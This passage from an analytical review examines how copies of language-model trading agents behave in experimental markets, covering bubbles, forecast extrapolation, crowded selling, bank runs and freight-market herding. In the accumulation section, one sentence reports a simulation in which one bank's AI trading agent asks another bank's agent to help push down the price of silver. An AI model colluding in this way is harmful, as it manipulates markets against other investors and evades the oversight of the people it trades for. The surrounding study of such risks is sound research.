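| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B: 113.8; Llama 3.3 70B: 0.05; Llama 4 Maverick: 8.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 106.0; GPT-4o: 27.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 49.7; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: 0.25 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 27.3; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 18.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B: 0.35; Qwen3 235B: 0.26 |
| Others | Grok 3: 3.1; Cogito V2: 0.25; DeepSeek V3: 0.001 |

A score of 113.8 means that the price was typically about 11 units away from 14. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are the same size and come from the same company, yet one produced the largest mispricing and the other almost none. Each market consisted entirely of copies of one model, so the difference must come mainly from how each model trades.

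A model's score in one of these experiments is also a poor guide to how it would price even a very similar asset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.5 here but 0.54 in Henning and colleagues' markets, and GPT-4o scored 27.6 here but 0.79 in theirs. Oddly, the larger errors occurred in the study that told the traders what the share was worth. The prompts and the number of rounds differed between the studies, and the model versions may have differed too.

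Some of the calmest markets seem to have had hardly any trading. With DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, the variance between the copies' portfolios was zero. Dividends were random, so copies with different numbers of shares would have had different wealth, and the copies must have kept almost exactly the four shares they started with. When no buyer's bid reached a seller's price, the software reported the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the market price. A steady price of 14 in such a market is good evidence that the copies agreed on the value, but an outsider trying to sell many shares might have found few buyers.

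### Extrapolation and disagreement

In each round, Ouyang and Sui's agents also forecast the price for that round and for two, five and ten rounds later. Their forecasts extrapolated recent price changes. After a 10% rise in the latest round, the return they expected over the next ten rounds was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than otherwise. Because the share had a constant value of 14, a rise was no reason to expect higher returns, and a price above 14 should eventually fall.

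Older price changes had less influence on the long-range forecasts. Ouyang and Sui compare this to the way human memory favors recent events. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt they print lists only the last three rounds' prices, so an agent could have learned about earlier changes only from its own notes.

The agents were more likely to buy when they forecast higher prices, and prices tended to rise in the round after bids exceeded offers. A small initial rise could therefore sustain itself for a while, as the agents expected further increases, bid more and pushed the price up again. Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell.

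The agents' notes suggest that many of them knew the share was overpriced. Ouyang and Sui had another model score the notes from 0 to 1 for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher than in other rounds. This plan is risky in a market of copies, because the expected buyers are likely to have the same plan. But the notes don't prove that this reasoning caused the purchases, and agents may simply write more about bubbles when they see one.

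Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the tendency of human investors to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Agents were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when their shares showed a gain. But the researchers set the purchase price of the initial shares at 14, the fundamental value, so a gain on those shares meant that they were overpriced. Selling was then the right decision and would have pushed the price back towards 14.

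For trade to happen, some copies have to buy while others sell. Across single-model and mixed markets, Ouyang and Sui found more trading when the agents' forecasts differed more. When the standard deviation of the forecasts rose by one unit, the money value of trading rose by about 217 units, compared with a baseline of about 65. High prices may explain part of this link. If share prices double, the same percentage disagreement gives twice the standard deviation, and the same number of traded shares is worth twice as much.

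### Forecasts that come true because everyone makes them

Extrapolation had much larger effects in Saxena and colleagues' markets, where the price depends on forecasts instead of orders. Six copies of one model forecast prices for 50 periods, and each price was their average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, so their forecasts are almost right even though the asset is worth 60.

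The price is always slightly closer to 60 than the average forecast, so a bubble can grow only if the forecasts keep rising. Whether it grows depends on how fast the traders expect it to grow.

Call the amount by which the price exceeds 60 the excess. When traders forecast the next period's price, they don't yet know the current one, so they are looking two periods beyond the last price they have seen. Suppose they all expect the excess to grow by a factor g each period. They forecast an excess of g² times the last one they know, and the price rule divides it by 1.05:

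actual growth factor = g² / 1.05

If the traders expect 5% growth, they get exactly 5%. Economists call this path a rational bubble, because everyone's forecasts are correct even though the price is far above fundamental value. If the traders expect 3%, they get 1%, and if they then lower their expectations to 1%, the excess starts to shrink and the price returns towards 60. But if they expect 10%, they get 15%, and if they then expect 15%, they get 26%. A modest difference in how strongly a model extrapolates can therefore determine whether the market stays calm or the price explodes.

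Prices also depend on how far ahead the traders forecast. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* tested copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with nearly the same price rule, but the traders forecast only one period beyond the last known price. The actual growth factor is then g / 1.05, always lower than the traders expected. If they adjust their expectations to match the growth they observe, the excess eventually dies out. Prices in those markets moved slowly towards 60.

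The same study also included markets in which higher forecasts lowered the price, as happens when farmers who expect high prices plant more. Errors shared by the copies do less damage in these markets than in ones where higher forecasts raise the price, because the traders discover the mistake immediately. Six forecasts of 70, for example, lead to a price of about 50. The copies' prices swung above and below 60 at first but settled there quickly.

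### Fifteen models, three kinds of market

Saxena and colleagues ran between 6 and 20 single-model markets for each of fifteen models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Five of the fifteen models produced bubbles. The human results come from the 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues, which the study recreated.

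| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

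With most of these models, prices peaked in about half the time they took with people, but with all except o3 they fell much more slowly. Most of the bubbles also grew significantly faster than the 5% path, so the forecasts were not simply following a rational bubble. Among o3 copies, only a sixth of the bubbles grew significantly faster than that path.

The height of the peaks is partly an artifact of the software, which rejected forecasts above 1,000. Traders learned of this limit only when they reached it. The highest possible price was therefore (1,000 + 3) / 1.05, or about 955, and the OLMO-Think markets peaked at 954 on average. The human experiment had the same limit, so the comparison is fair, but nobody knows how high prices would have gone without it or what would have ended the rise.

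Markets formed no bubbles with seven other models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma and two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1. The average price was 26% above fundamental value with GPT-4o Mini and within 14% of it with the other six, although their prices fluctuated. With each of the seven, at least 79% of the agents still made forecasts that failed a standard test for bias.

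GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability that make bold forecasts. Weaker models don't project an accelerating trend, while the strongest calculate the fundamental value and stick to it. The best evidence that more ability can make bubbles more likely comes from Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Its copies formed bubbles in all 20 markets when they reasoned first and in none of the 40 when they didn't. Since the model was the same, the reasoning must have made the difference, though the same test on a stronger model might well have the opposite result.

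The strongest models may also have recognized the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the 2008 study, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main result. But o3 could also identify the study, and its copies formed a bubble every time, so recognition doesn't guarantee a calm market. A model that has never seen the study can also work out that 3 divided by 0.05 is 60.

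### Why copies differ but their markets repeat

Saxena and colleagues split the forecasters' average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = dispersion error + common error

Dispersion error is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average forecast. Common error is the squared distance between the group's average forecast and the actual price. Both are averaged over all periods.

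Suppose six copies forecast 80, 90, 100, 100, 110 and 120, and the price turns out to be 130. Their average forecast is 100, so the common error is 30², or 900. The forecasts are 20, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 20 away from the average, and squaring and averaging those distances gives a dispersion error of about 167. The two add up to about 1,067, which is the average of the copies' squared errors.

For four of the five models that formed bubbles (all but o3-mini), the common error tended to be larger than the dispersion error. For most of the models without bubbles, the dispersion error was larger. Total errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times as large in the models that formed bubbles, mainly because prices in their markets moved much more.

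Although copies of one model make different forecasts, 14 of the 15 models either produced a bubble in every run or never produced one. The price rule explains most of this consistency. It uses only the average forecast, and averaging largely cancels individual differences but not a shared tendency to extrapolate. In the example, the individual forecasts have a standard deviation of about 13, but if their differences are independent, the average of six forecasts has a standard deviation of only about 5.

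Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in 6 of 15 markets. Its forecasts may be close to the point at which a price rise leads to further rises, in which case small early differences could determine whether a bubble forms.

It is also less certain for some models than for others that repeated runs give the same result. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in all 20 of its markets, which is strong evidence, but Saxena and colleagues ran only six markets each for seven of the fifteen models. A model with a 70% chance of forming a bubble in any one market would still have about a 12% chance of forming bubbles in all six. Markets that mixed six different models were clearly less predictable, with bubbles in about half of the runs.

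The formula for common error measures the distance from the actual price, although an appendix to the study describes it as the distance from fundamental value. In a rational bubble, everyone forecasts the price correctly, so the common error is zero even though the price may be ten times what the asset is worth. A low common error therefore doesn't show that a market is pricing an asset correctly.

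### Buyers and sellers who know only their own limits

In the experiments above, every copy could calculate the asset's value from the same instructions. In many real markets, no trader knows the right price, and it has to emerge from what different people are willing to pay. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs in this kind of market, using a classic experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962.

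Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each received a private limit between $0.75 and $3.25. Buyers profit by paying less than their limit, and sellers by charging more than theirs. At $2, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, and those six trades produce the largest possible total profit. The traders were not told this price. Each round gave traders up to 300 turns, in random order, to improve on the best current bid or offer or to accept the other side's.

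Struski and colleagues ran ten markets of five rounds each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price spread in the table is the standard deviation of prices around $2, as a percentage of $2. Efficiency is the share of the possible profit that the traders earned.

| Traders | Trades, first and last round | Average price | Price spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
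| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| People (1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | Not reported |

People's prices were within a few cents of $2 by the end. None of the models came as close, and only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest, improved steadily as people did. Gemini's prices were more scattered in the last round than in the first.

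The agents mostly improved on earlier offers by one cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best offer is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes about 100 successful turns, a third of the round. GPT-5.4 agents were especially patient and rarely traded until the gap had almost disappeared, so rounds often ended with profitable trades still available. A patient trader can do well among impatient ones, but when all 22 traders wait for a better price, few of them get to trade. Gemini agents accepted gaps of about $0.50 on average, which produced more trades and may also explain why their prices varied so much.

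Copies of GPT-5.4 also opened differently depending on which side made the first offer. Traders on that side usually tried to earn a profit, but traders on the other side almost always opened at their own limit, where they would earn nothing, although they could have asked for more and conceded later. The order was random, so chance determined which side gave up its bargaining position.

The gap between models and people may be partly due to the limit of 300 turns. Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might complete more trades in longer rounds, but argue that slow convergence is still a drawback. The human figures also come from a single session, while the model figures are averages over ten. Even so, these results qualify the evidence from the calm markets at 14 and 60. Copies may agree immediately on a value they can calculate, but may still fail to find a price together when each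 knows only part of what determines it.

### Newer models and real money

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in these experiments, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Most of the evidence on bubbles comes from older models. Henning and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, Ouyang and Sui tested none newer than 2025, and the most advanced models that Saxena and colleagues tested were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash. In Ross and colleagues' markets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 kept prices fairly close to fundamental value until false comments misled them. Fayaz and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, but those agents' orders could not move prices.

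Several of the more recent models in these studies kept prices near fundamental value where older ones did not. This trend is encouraging, but a short calculation gives the right answer in those markets. In a market without such a shortcut, Struski and colleagues' larger models did worse than the small one, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them ran on Qwen3-235B. A version of the same model kept the price within about half a unit of 14 in Ouyang and Sui's market. Users funded the agents and could adjust their settings and strategy instructions, so the copies were far less uniform than those in the experiments. The agents traded twelve memecoins, tokens based on jokes or internet trends. Memecoins pay no dividends,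 so they have no fundamental value to compare with their prices.

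## How crowded selling deepens price falls

A fall in price can lead to further falls even if no trader forecasts them. If many traders have a rule to sell after a loss, a fall triggers their selling, which lowers the price further and triggers more selling. The danger is greatest when a position is crowded, meaning that many traders hold it and tend to sell it at the same time.

The Bank of England is examining whether what it calls herding among AI agents could amplify sell-offs in times of stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

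### The selling multiplier

Let k be the further fall that results from the selling that a one-unit fall triggers. If bad news lowers a price by 5% and k is 0.4, the first wave of selling lowers it by another 2%. That 2% triggers selling that lowers it by 0.8%, and so on. The total is the first fall multiplied by 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. Call this sum S. Everything after its first term is k times the whole sum, so S = 1 + kS, which gives:

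total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

| k | First fall | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 4% | 3.2% | 2.56% | 25% |

Doubling k from 0.4 to 0.8 triples the total fall, and at 0.9 the total would be 50%. If k is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because the waves of selling never shrink. A real fall would then end only when the sellers ran out of shares or other investors started buying.

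Proposition 2 in Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* is the same formula, but it also breaks k down into its causes:

k = agents' share of the market × share of their money that follows the rule × amount sold per unit of price fall × price impact

The third factor depends on the rule. Suppose a client has $100, wants to keep at least $80, and holds $3 of shares for every dollar above that floor, so $60 in total. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the client has $94, which is $14 above the floor. Under the rule, the client can now hold only $42 of shares, so the agent sells $12 worth, or 1.2% of the portfolio for each 1% fall. If such portfolios made up 10% of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowered prices by 3%, k would be 0.1 × 1.2 × 3, or 0.36.

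This formula doesn't depend on which language model the traders use. A thousand different programs with the same selling rule would have the same k as a thousand copies of one model. Investors had the same problem in October 1987, when portfolios with $60–90 billion in shares followed rules for selling as prices fell. A shared model matters if it leads traders to adopt the same rule, or if it makes them all sell at the start.

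Kohli checked the proposition by simulating repeated rounds of selling. With k at 0.95, the total price fall was 19.9 times the first fall, compared with 20 in theory. The simulation used the same assumptions as the proof, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that markets behave this way. One doubtful assumption is that every sale moves the price by the same amount. Kohli's main model instead uses a square-root rule common in research on trading, under which four times the sales move the price only twice as far. Each additional sale then moves the price less, so the spiral weakens as it grows.

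### Language models that sell into a fall

Some language models sell after a price fall even when no rule requires it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* asked three models what they would do with a position after various price changes, nine times for each situation. DeepSeek V4 Flash tended to sell when the price was falling and its position showed a loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought some dips, and GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price changes alone. Simulated traders then bought and sold at the rates found in the models' answers.

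The researchers then had an outside seller sell 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents in the market, the price fell 9.2% before recovering. It fell 13.8% with 200 copies of DeepSeek, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. With 800 copies of Gemini, it fell only 11.6%, and copies of Luna made no difference.

The fall with 200 DeepSeek copies was 1.5 times the original, which would correspond to a k of one third. If k grew in proportion to the number of copies, as in the linear formula, 400 copies would have caused a fall of 27.6%, and with 800 the fall would have had no limit. The actual falls were much smaller, probably because an agent that has sold its whole position can't sell more, and because the market's value traders buy more as the price drops.

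When 400 copies of DeepSeek made trading decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because the copies sold more before the value traders could absorb the orders.

How far prices fell also depended heavily on the design of the safety rule. A stop-loss automatically sells a position once the price falls to a set level. With stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each group of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. But when the software barred agents from trading after a 3% loss instead of selling their shares, 400 copies of DeepSeek no longer deepened the crash. A ten-minute freeze on the agents' orders after a sharp fall worked equally well. The pause that US exchanges use for large stocks helped less, and the price still fell 12.9%.

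These agents could trade only one asset, so any agent that sold it could only move into cash. Investors who can choose among many shares may sell one to buy another, which doesn't necessarily lower the market as a whole.

### Kohli's market of AI advisers

Kohli's main simulation has twenty large American companies' shares, and AI agents that manage money for a few thousand clients. By default, the agents control 5% of the market. Each day they go through four steps:

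1. Each agent forms a view of every share's likely return. The view has the same common, provider and personal components as in Kohli's formula for the average correlation, and recent returns also influence it.
2. The agent shifts the client's portfolio towards the shares it favors, but only if the client talks to it that day. Clients do so more often after large market moves.
3. Automated risk rules check the portfolio. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which cuts shareholdings when prices swing more. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves them once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak.
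4. The agent makes all the resulting trades at once.

The shares' underlying returns come from stretches of real price history between 1990 and 2022. The agents' net orders then move each price according to the square-root rule, and the effect fades as other investors absorb the imbalance. Kohli compares the resulting prices with the prices without those orders. The main outcome, called the tail loss here, is a threshold for the five-day price fall caused by the agents. Only the worst 1% of periods have a larger fall.

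The tail loss grew with adoption, from 0.62% when agents controlled 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Quadrupling the agents' share roughly doubled the loss, in line with the square-root rule. The agents' speed also affected the loss. Traditional automated advisers with the same views, who reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates, caused tail losses a third to a half smaller.

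Kohli also replayed past crises with agents controlling 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash, originally a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the fall to the bottom 1.5 percentage points smaller, because they had sold early and were buying again before the market got there.

The self-feeding loop seems to have contributed little to the selling. Kohli also ran a version with linear price impact in which every agent had a risk rule. Even when those agents held a fifth of the market, the estimated k reached only 0.06, which would deepen a fall by about 6%. So most of the selling was a common response to turbulence that began outside the agents' trading. But the loop's effect stays small only if other investors continue to buy. When Kohli let price impact rise as much as threefold in turbulent periods, one of three simulated markets collapsed without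 limit.

### Why more providers made no difference

Replacing today's concentrated providers with ten equal ones changed the tail loss by 0%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. Both versions used the same clients and underlying returns, which makes the comparison fairly precise. In another test, Kohli generated 240 markets with random settings and tried to predict each one's later tail loss from its earlier behavior. In markets held back for testing, an index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in tail loss, and provider concentration explained none.

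This is surprising, since agents built on the same model have similar views, and their effective number is only about two. The main reason is that an agent that favors one share usually buys it with money from another, so even when all the agents agree, they mostly move money between shares. They move money out of the market only if they turn against most of the twenty shares at once.

That rarely happens in Kohli's model. If views of different shares vary independently, as they appear to in the equations, the average of twenty views varies only about 22% (1/√20) as much as a single view. The portfolio rule further dampens bets on all shares together, because it treats them as riskier than bets on one share against another.

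Kohli drops this assumption in a separate experiment, in which false information makes agents too pessimistic for five days. Concentration then matters a great deal:

| Who receives the false information | Share of agents affected | Largest market fall caused |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
| Largest provider, enterprise shares | 40% | 0.67% |
| Largest provider, consumer shares | 80% | 1.05% |
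| Every provider | 100% | 1.22–1.28% |

With ten equal providers, an error by one does less than a fifth of the damage it would do if providers had the same market shares as in the consumer market, but this gives no protection when every provider receives the same error. The finding that concentration doesn't matter therefore applies to markets where shared views are mainly about which stocks to prefer. It would be unsafe to apply it to a market where copies of one model can all decide to hold cash.

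Some evidence points the other way. The tail loss was lower when agents extrapolated strongly from past returns, even though this should make them pessimistic about many shares at once after a market fall. It was 2.00% with no extrapolation and 1.79% with three times the usual amount. Larger bets on the agents' views did not raise it either. Providers would matter only if agents' views changed suddenly across the whole market, and Kohli has no data on how often this happens with real language models.

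Kohli also reports that concentration slightly reduced the tail loss in some settings. When agents made larger bets, the loss was 2.05% with fully independent views and 1.44% with a single provider. Kohli attributes this to shared preferences, which leave some stocks with unusually many buyers who absorb part of the general selling. The size of the gap is uncertain, since two sets of runs for the same default market gave estimates of 1.41% and 1.95%.

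### Spreading out the sales

Kohli tested several ways to reduce the tail loss, each against an otherwise identical market.

| Change | Tail loss | Clients' risk-adjusted return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 points (±0.22) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 points (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 points (±0.13) |
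| Participation breaker | −35% (±4) | 0.00 points (±0.21) |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 points (±0.28) |
| Slower trades, varied rules and breaker together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 points (±0.34) |

When the agents' combined trading exceeds 20% of a day's normal volume, the participation breaker caps it at 10%. The breaker was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trades and varied rules, because the agents then rarely tried to trade so much at once.

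Adding noise to the agents' decisions backfired. The agents replaced their portfolios about eleven times a year instead of once, which cost clients money, and their risk rules still made them sell at the same time. Varying the limits in those rules from client to client worked because clients with different limits sell on different days, which gives the market time to recover between sales.

The best remedy depended on the rule. For volatility targets, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. Turbulence from outside triggers these rules for everyone, so slower trading can't prevent the signal. For drawdown controls, slower trading cut the loss by 34%, because each client would otherwise sell half of its shares at once. Varying the settings had no clear effect, because clients hold different proportions of shares and so already reach a 15% loss at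 different times.

The combined remedy cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under fourteen other sets of assumptions. But all fourteen are variations on a single author's calibrated model, whose agents are equations rather than live language models. A real agent might ignore its risk rule, or read about other agents' selling and sell early. Kohli also leaves out professional traders, who might learn to anticipate the agents' sales and could soften or deepen the falls.

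### Runs on a bank

In a bank run, depositors withdraw money instead of selling shares, and each withdrawal weakens the bank for those who stay. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated such runs with a system called FRAIL. Fifteen depositors, all copies of the same model, had 15 units of money in a bank for up to twelve rounds. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit, and staying until the end paid 1.114 if the bank survived.

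The bank had 1.125 units in cash. After that ran out, it had to sell long-term assets for 0.85 each, although they would have been worth 1.131 each at the end. Paying out one unit this way cost the bank 1.131/0.85, or 1.33 units of future value, but removed only 1.114 units of future debt. The bank became insolvent once withdrawals exceeded 8.48 units.

Seven models each went through five of these episodes, and the bank failed in 77% of them. A second game had eight lenders whose loans to one borrower came due at different times. Each lender could demand repayment or renew its loan. The borrower failed in 83% of episodes, usually before its first assets had matured. Both the bank and the borrower could have paid everyone in full if the agents had waited.

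Results varied widely by model. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5 caused the bank to fail in every episode but let the borrower survive in three out of five. Copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saved the bank but caused the borrower to fail in every episode.

Self-protection can cause these failures even if no two depositors use the same model. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that withdrawing is reasonable for a depositor who expects others to withdraw. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who were not copies of one another, asked for more than $40 billion in a single day. Testing whether copies are more prone to runs would require comparing them with depositors on different models, or with people. The baseline has no mixed-model control, so the 77% cannot be attributed to a shared model.

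The design may also have encouraged runs. The depositors' instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. In each round, depositors stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew the outcome. Even a depositor who states only 7% each time has a 58% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds. If all fifteen did this, expected withdrawals would be about 8.7 units, enough to make the bank insolvent. Fu and colleagues did not test a version in which depositors decide directly whether to withdraw.

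One of the safeguards tested against bank failure let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give several rounds' notice before withdrawing. Members could also see how much money the group had locked in. With this safeguard, bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. The bank always survived with copies of Claude Sonnet 5, GLM, Qwen, MiniMax or DeepSeek, but with the two OpenAI models it survived only once in ten episodes.

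Coalitions succeeded partly because they limited how much could be withdrawn. If at least 6.52 of the 15 units are locked in, withdrawals cannot exceed 8.48, and coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 in the first round alone. Depositors outside the coalition also put their probability of withdrawing at around 20% throughout, whereas without coalitions it rose towards 53%. Paying depositors to stay was less effective, with a failure rate of 46%, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts.

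Messages between depositors also affect the risk of a run. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used a language model to simulate depositors who could read one another's posts, and varied how densely the network connected them. More connections within a bank made runs more likely and faster even though the bank's finances were the same, a difference that a shared model alone can't explain.

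### Identical investors who disagree

An experiment published by the European Central Bank (ECB) found that copies of one model can disagree about whether to run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could redeem their shares immediately for 1 unit each. The fund had to sell assets at a loss to pay them, so those who stayed received:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

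W is the number who redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5 and staying is better when θ is above about 0.77. In between, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. At θ = 0.55, for example, staying pays 1.10 if nobody redeems and 0.72 if the other 29 all do. Staying is better at that θ as long as no more than 13 others redeem.

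The researchers compared two kinds of investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. After 500,000 rounds of practice, all 30 algorithms, which had learned separately, redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

The second kind were 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 with identical prompts and a temperature of zero, the least random setting. They all made the same choice when θ was very low or very high, but split in the middle range. Some copies predicted that the others would recognize staying as best for everyone, and stayed. Others assigned equal odds to the rest staying or redeeming, or planned for the worst case, and redeemed. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs of the model, which are enough to change its reasoning when several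 lines of argument seem equally good.

The copies of R1 and the Q-learning algorithms also reacted differently to the risk of default. In another version, θ was the probability that the fund would pay anything to those who stayed. The copies of R1 calculated average payoffs and behaved much as before. The Q-learning algorithms redeemed even when staying was clearly better on average. After a few defaults they stopped staying, so they had no new payoffs to correct their low estimates of staying.

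The copies of R1 reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, even though different information usually makes traders less alike. The estimates gave the copies a common way to predict one another, and they all now expected the others to redeem below some cut-off. When the estimates were very precise, almost all the copies switched from redeeming to staying at about the same θ. With less precise estimates and θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

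The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, treats disagreement among copies as a risk because it makes the outcome harder to predict. That may be too pessimistic. If each of 30 copies independently redeems with a probability of 50%, the share that redeems has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 50 if all the copies followed a single coin toss. The researchers ran the experiment three times with R1, too few to measure well how much that share varies.

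The results with R1 show that a shared model doesn't guarantee a shared decision, at least when the arguments are finely balanced. But the investors chose only once and never saw anyone else redeem, so one redemption couldn't prompt another. Fu and colleagues' depositors learned after every round how much money had left the bank and then chose again. There, copies that disagree at first can still produce a run, because early withdrawals give the rest a reason to follow.

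## Building up the same holdings, and collusion

A crowded sell-off can happen only if many traders have first bought the same asset. In coordinated accumulation, several traders build up holdings of one asset over the same period, until together they own a large part of it. Copies of a language model could do this in three ways:

- **Parallel buying:** each copy buys for its own reasons, and would do so even if it were the only copy. This is a common response.
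- **Tacit collusion:** the copies exchange no messages, but each limits its buying to keep the price low, because the others would react if it didn't.
- **Explicit agreement:** the copies arrange their trades by message. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), for example, a simulated trading agent for UBS asks Deutsche Bank's agent to help push the price of silver down.

Suppose 100 copies of a model work for 100 unrelated owners, and each buys 0.1% of the same company. Together they hold 10%, but each owner can vote or sell only 0.1% and may not know that the other 99 exist. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company has to disclose it, but each of these owners is far below that threshold. The combined stake matters mostly when the copies sell. If the same news makes them all sell, the market has to absorb a tenth of the company at once, as if one large owner had sold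 out.

### Somebody has to sell

Every share a copy buys comes from another trader, so the copies as a group can gain shares only if traders outside the group sell to them.

Suppose 100 copies own all 1,000 shares of a company, ten each, and value them at $14 a share. Good news then raises every copy's estimate to $20. All of them will now pay up to $20 a share, and none will sell for less. The price rises to about $20, but each copy still has ten shares. If the copies had owned only 50 shares, and people who still valued them at $14 had owned the other 950, the copies could have bought hundreds of shares at prices between $14 and $20.

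A market made up only of copies of one model can't show the group accumulating shares, because the copies trade only with each other. The twenty copies in each of Henning and colleagues' single-model markets started with 80 shares between them and still had 80 however much they traded. Other designs make accumulation too easy because the agents never run short of sellers. Ross and colleagues' market maker sold to anyone who wanted to buy. Song tracked agents' combined positions, but those agents traded at recorded prices without needing another agent to sell to them.

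### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which supply was scarce. Fifty language-model agents each had one load to ship every day for thirty days, and chose among twenty trucking companies (carriers). Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room left. Carriers with too many requests raised their prices, and carriers with spare capacity lowered them. Each agent had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, but their prompts were otherwise identical.

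On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices from agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the run. The agents could not see one another's choices, so they were responding in the same way, not copying one another. Agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same favorite when they faced the same carriers. In one set, the favorite was the cheapest of the reliable, established carriers, a sensible choice for any single shipper.

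The agents then spread out. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. In one run, the original favorite's share fell from 74% to about 12%.

Capacity limits caused most of the favorite carrier's loss of customers. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust a fifth as fast, the favorite lost customers more slowly but ended up with about the same share, because a full carrier had to turn loads away whatever it charged. This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved their gains from trade. It was also unreliable, since in at least one of ten runs the top three carriers still had more than 60% of first choices at the end.

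Telling the agents how much room each carrier had left worked much better than waiting for the market to correct itself. It cut the top three's final share from an average of 46% over the ten runs to 29%, and roughly doubled the shippers' gains. Dividing the shippers among the three models gave a share of 41%, but with five runs, the difference from 46% could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

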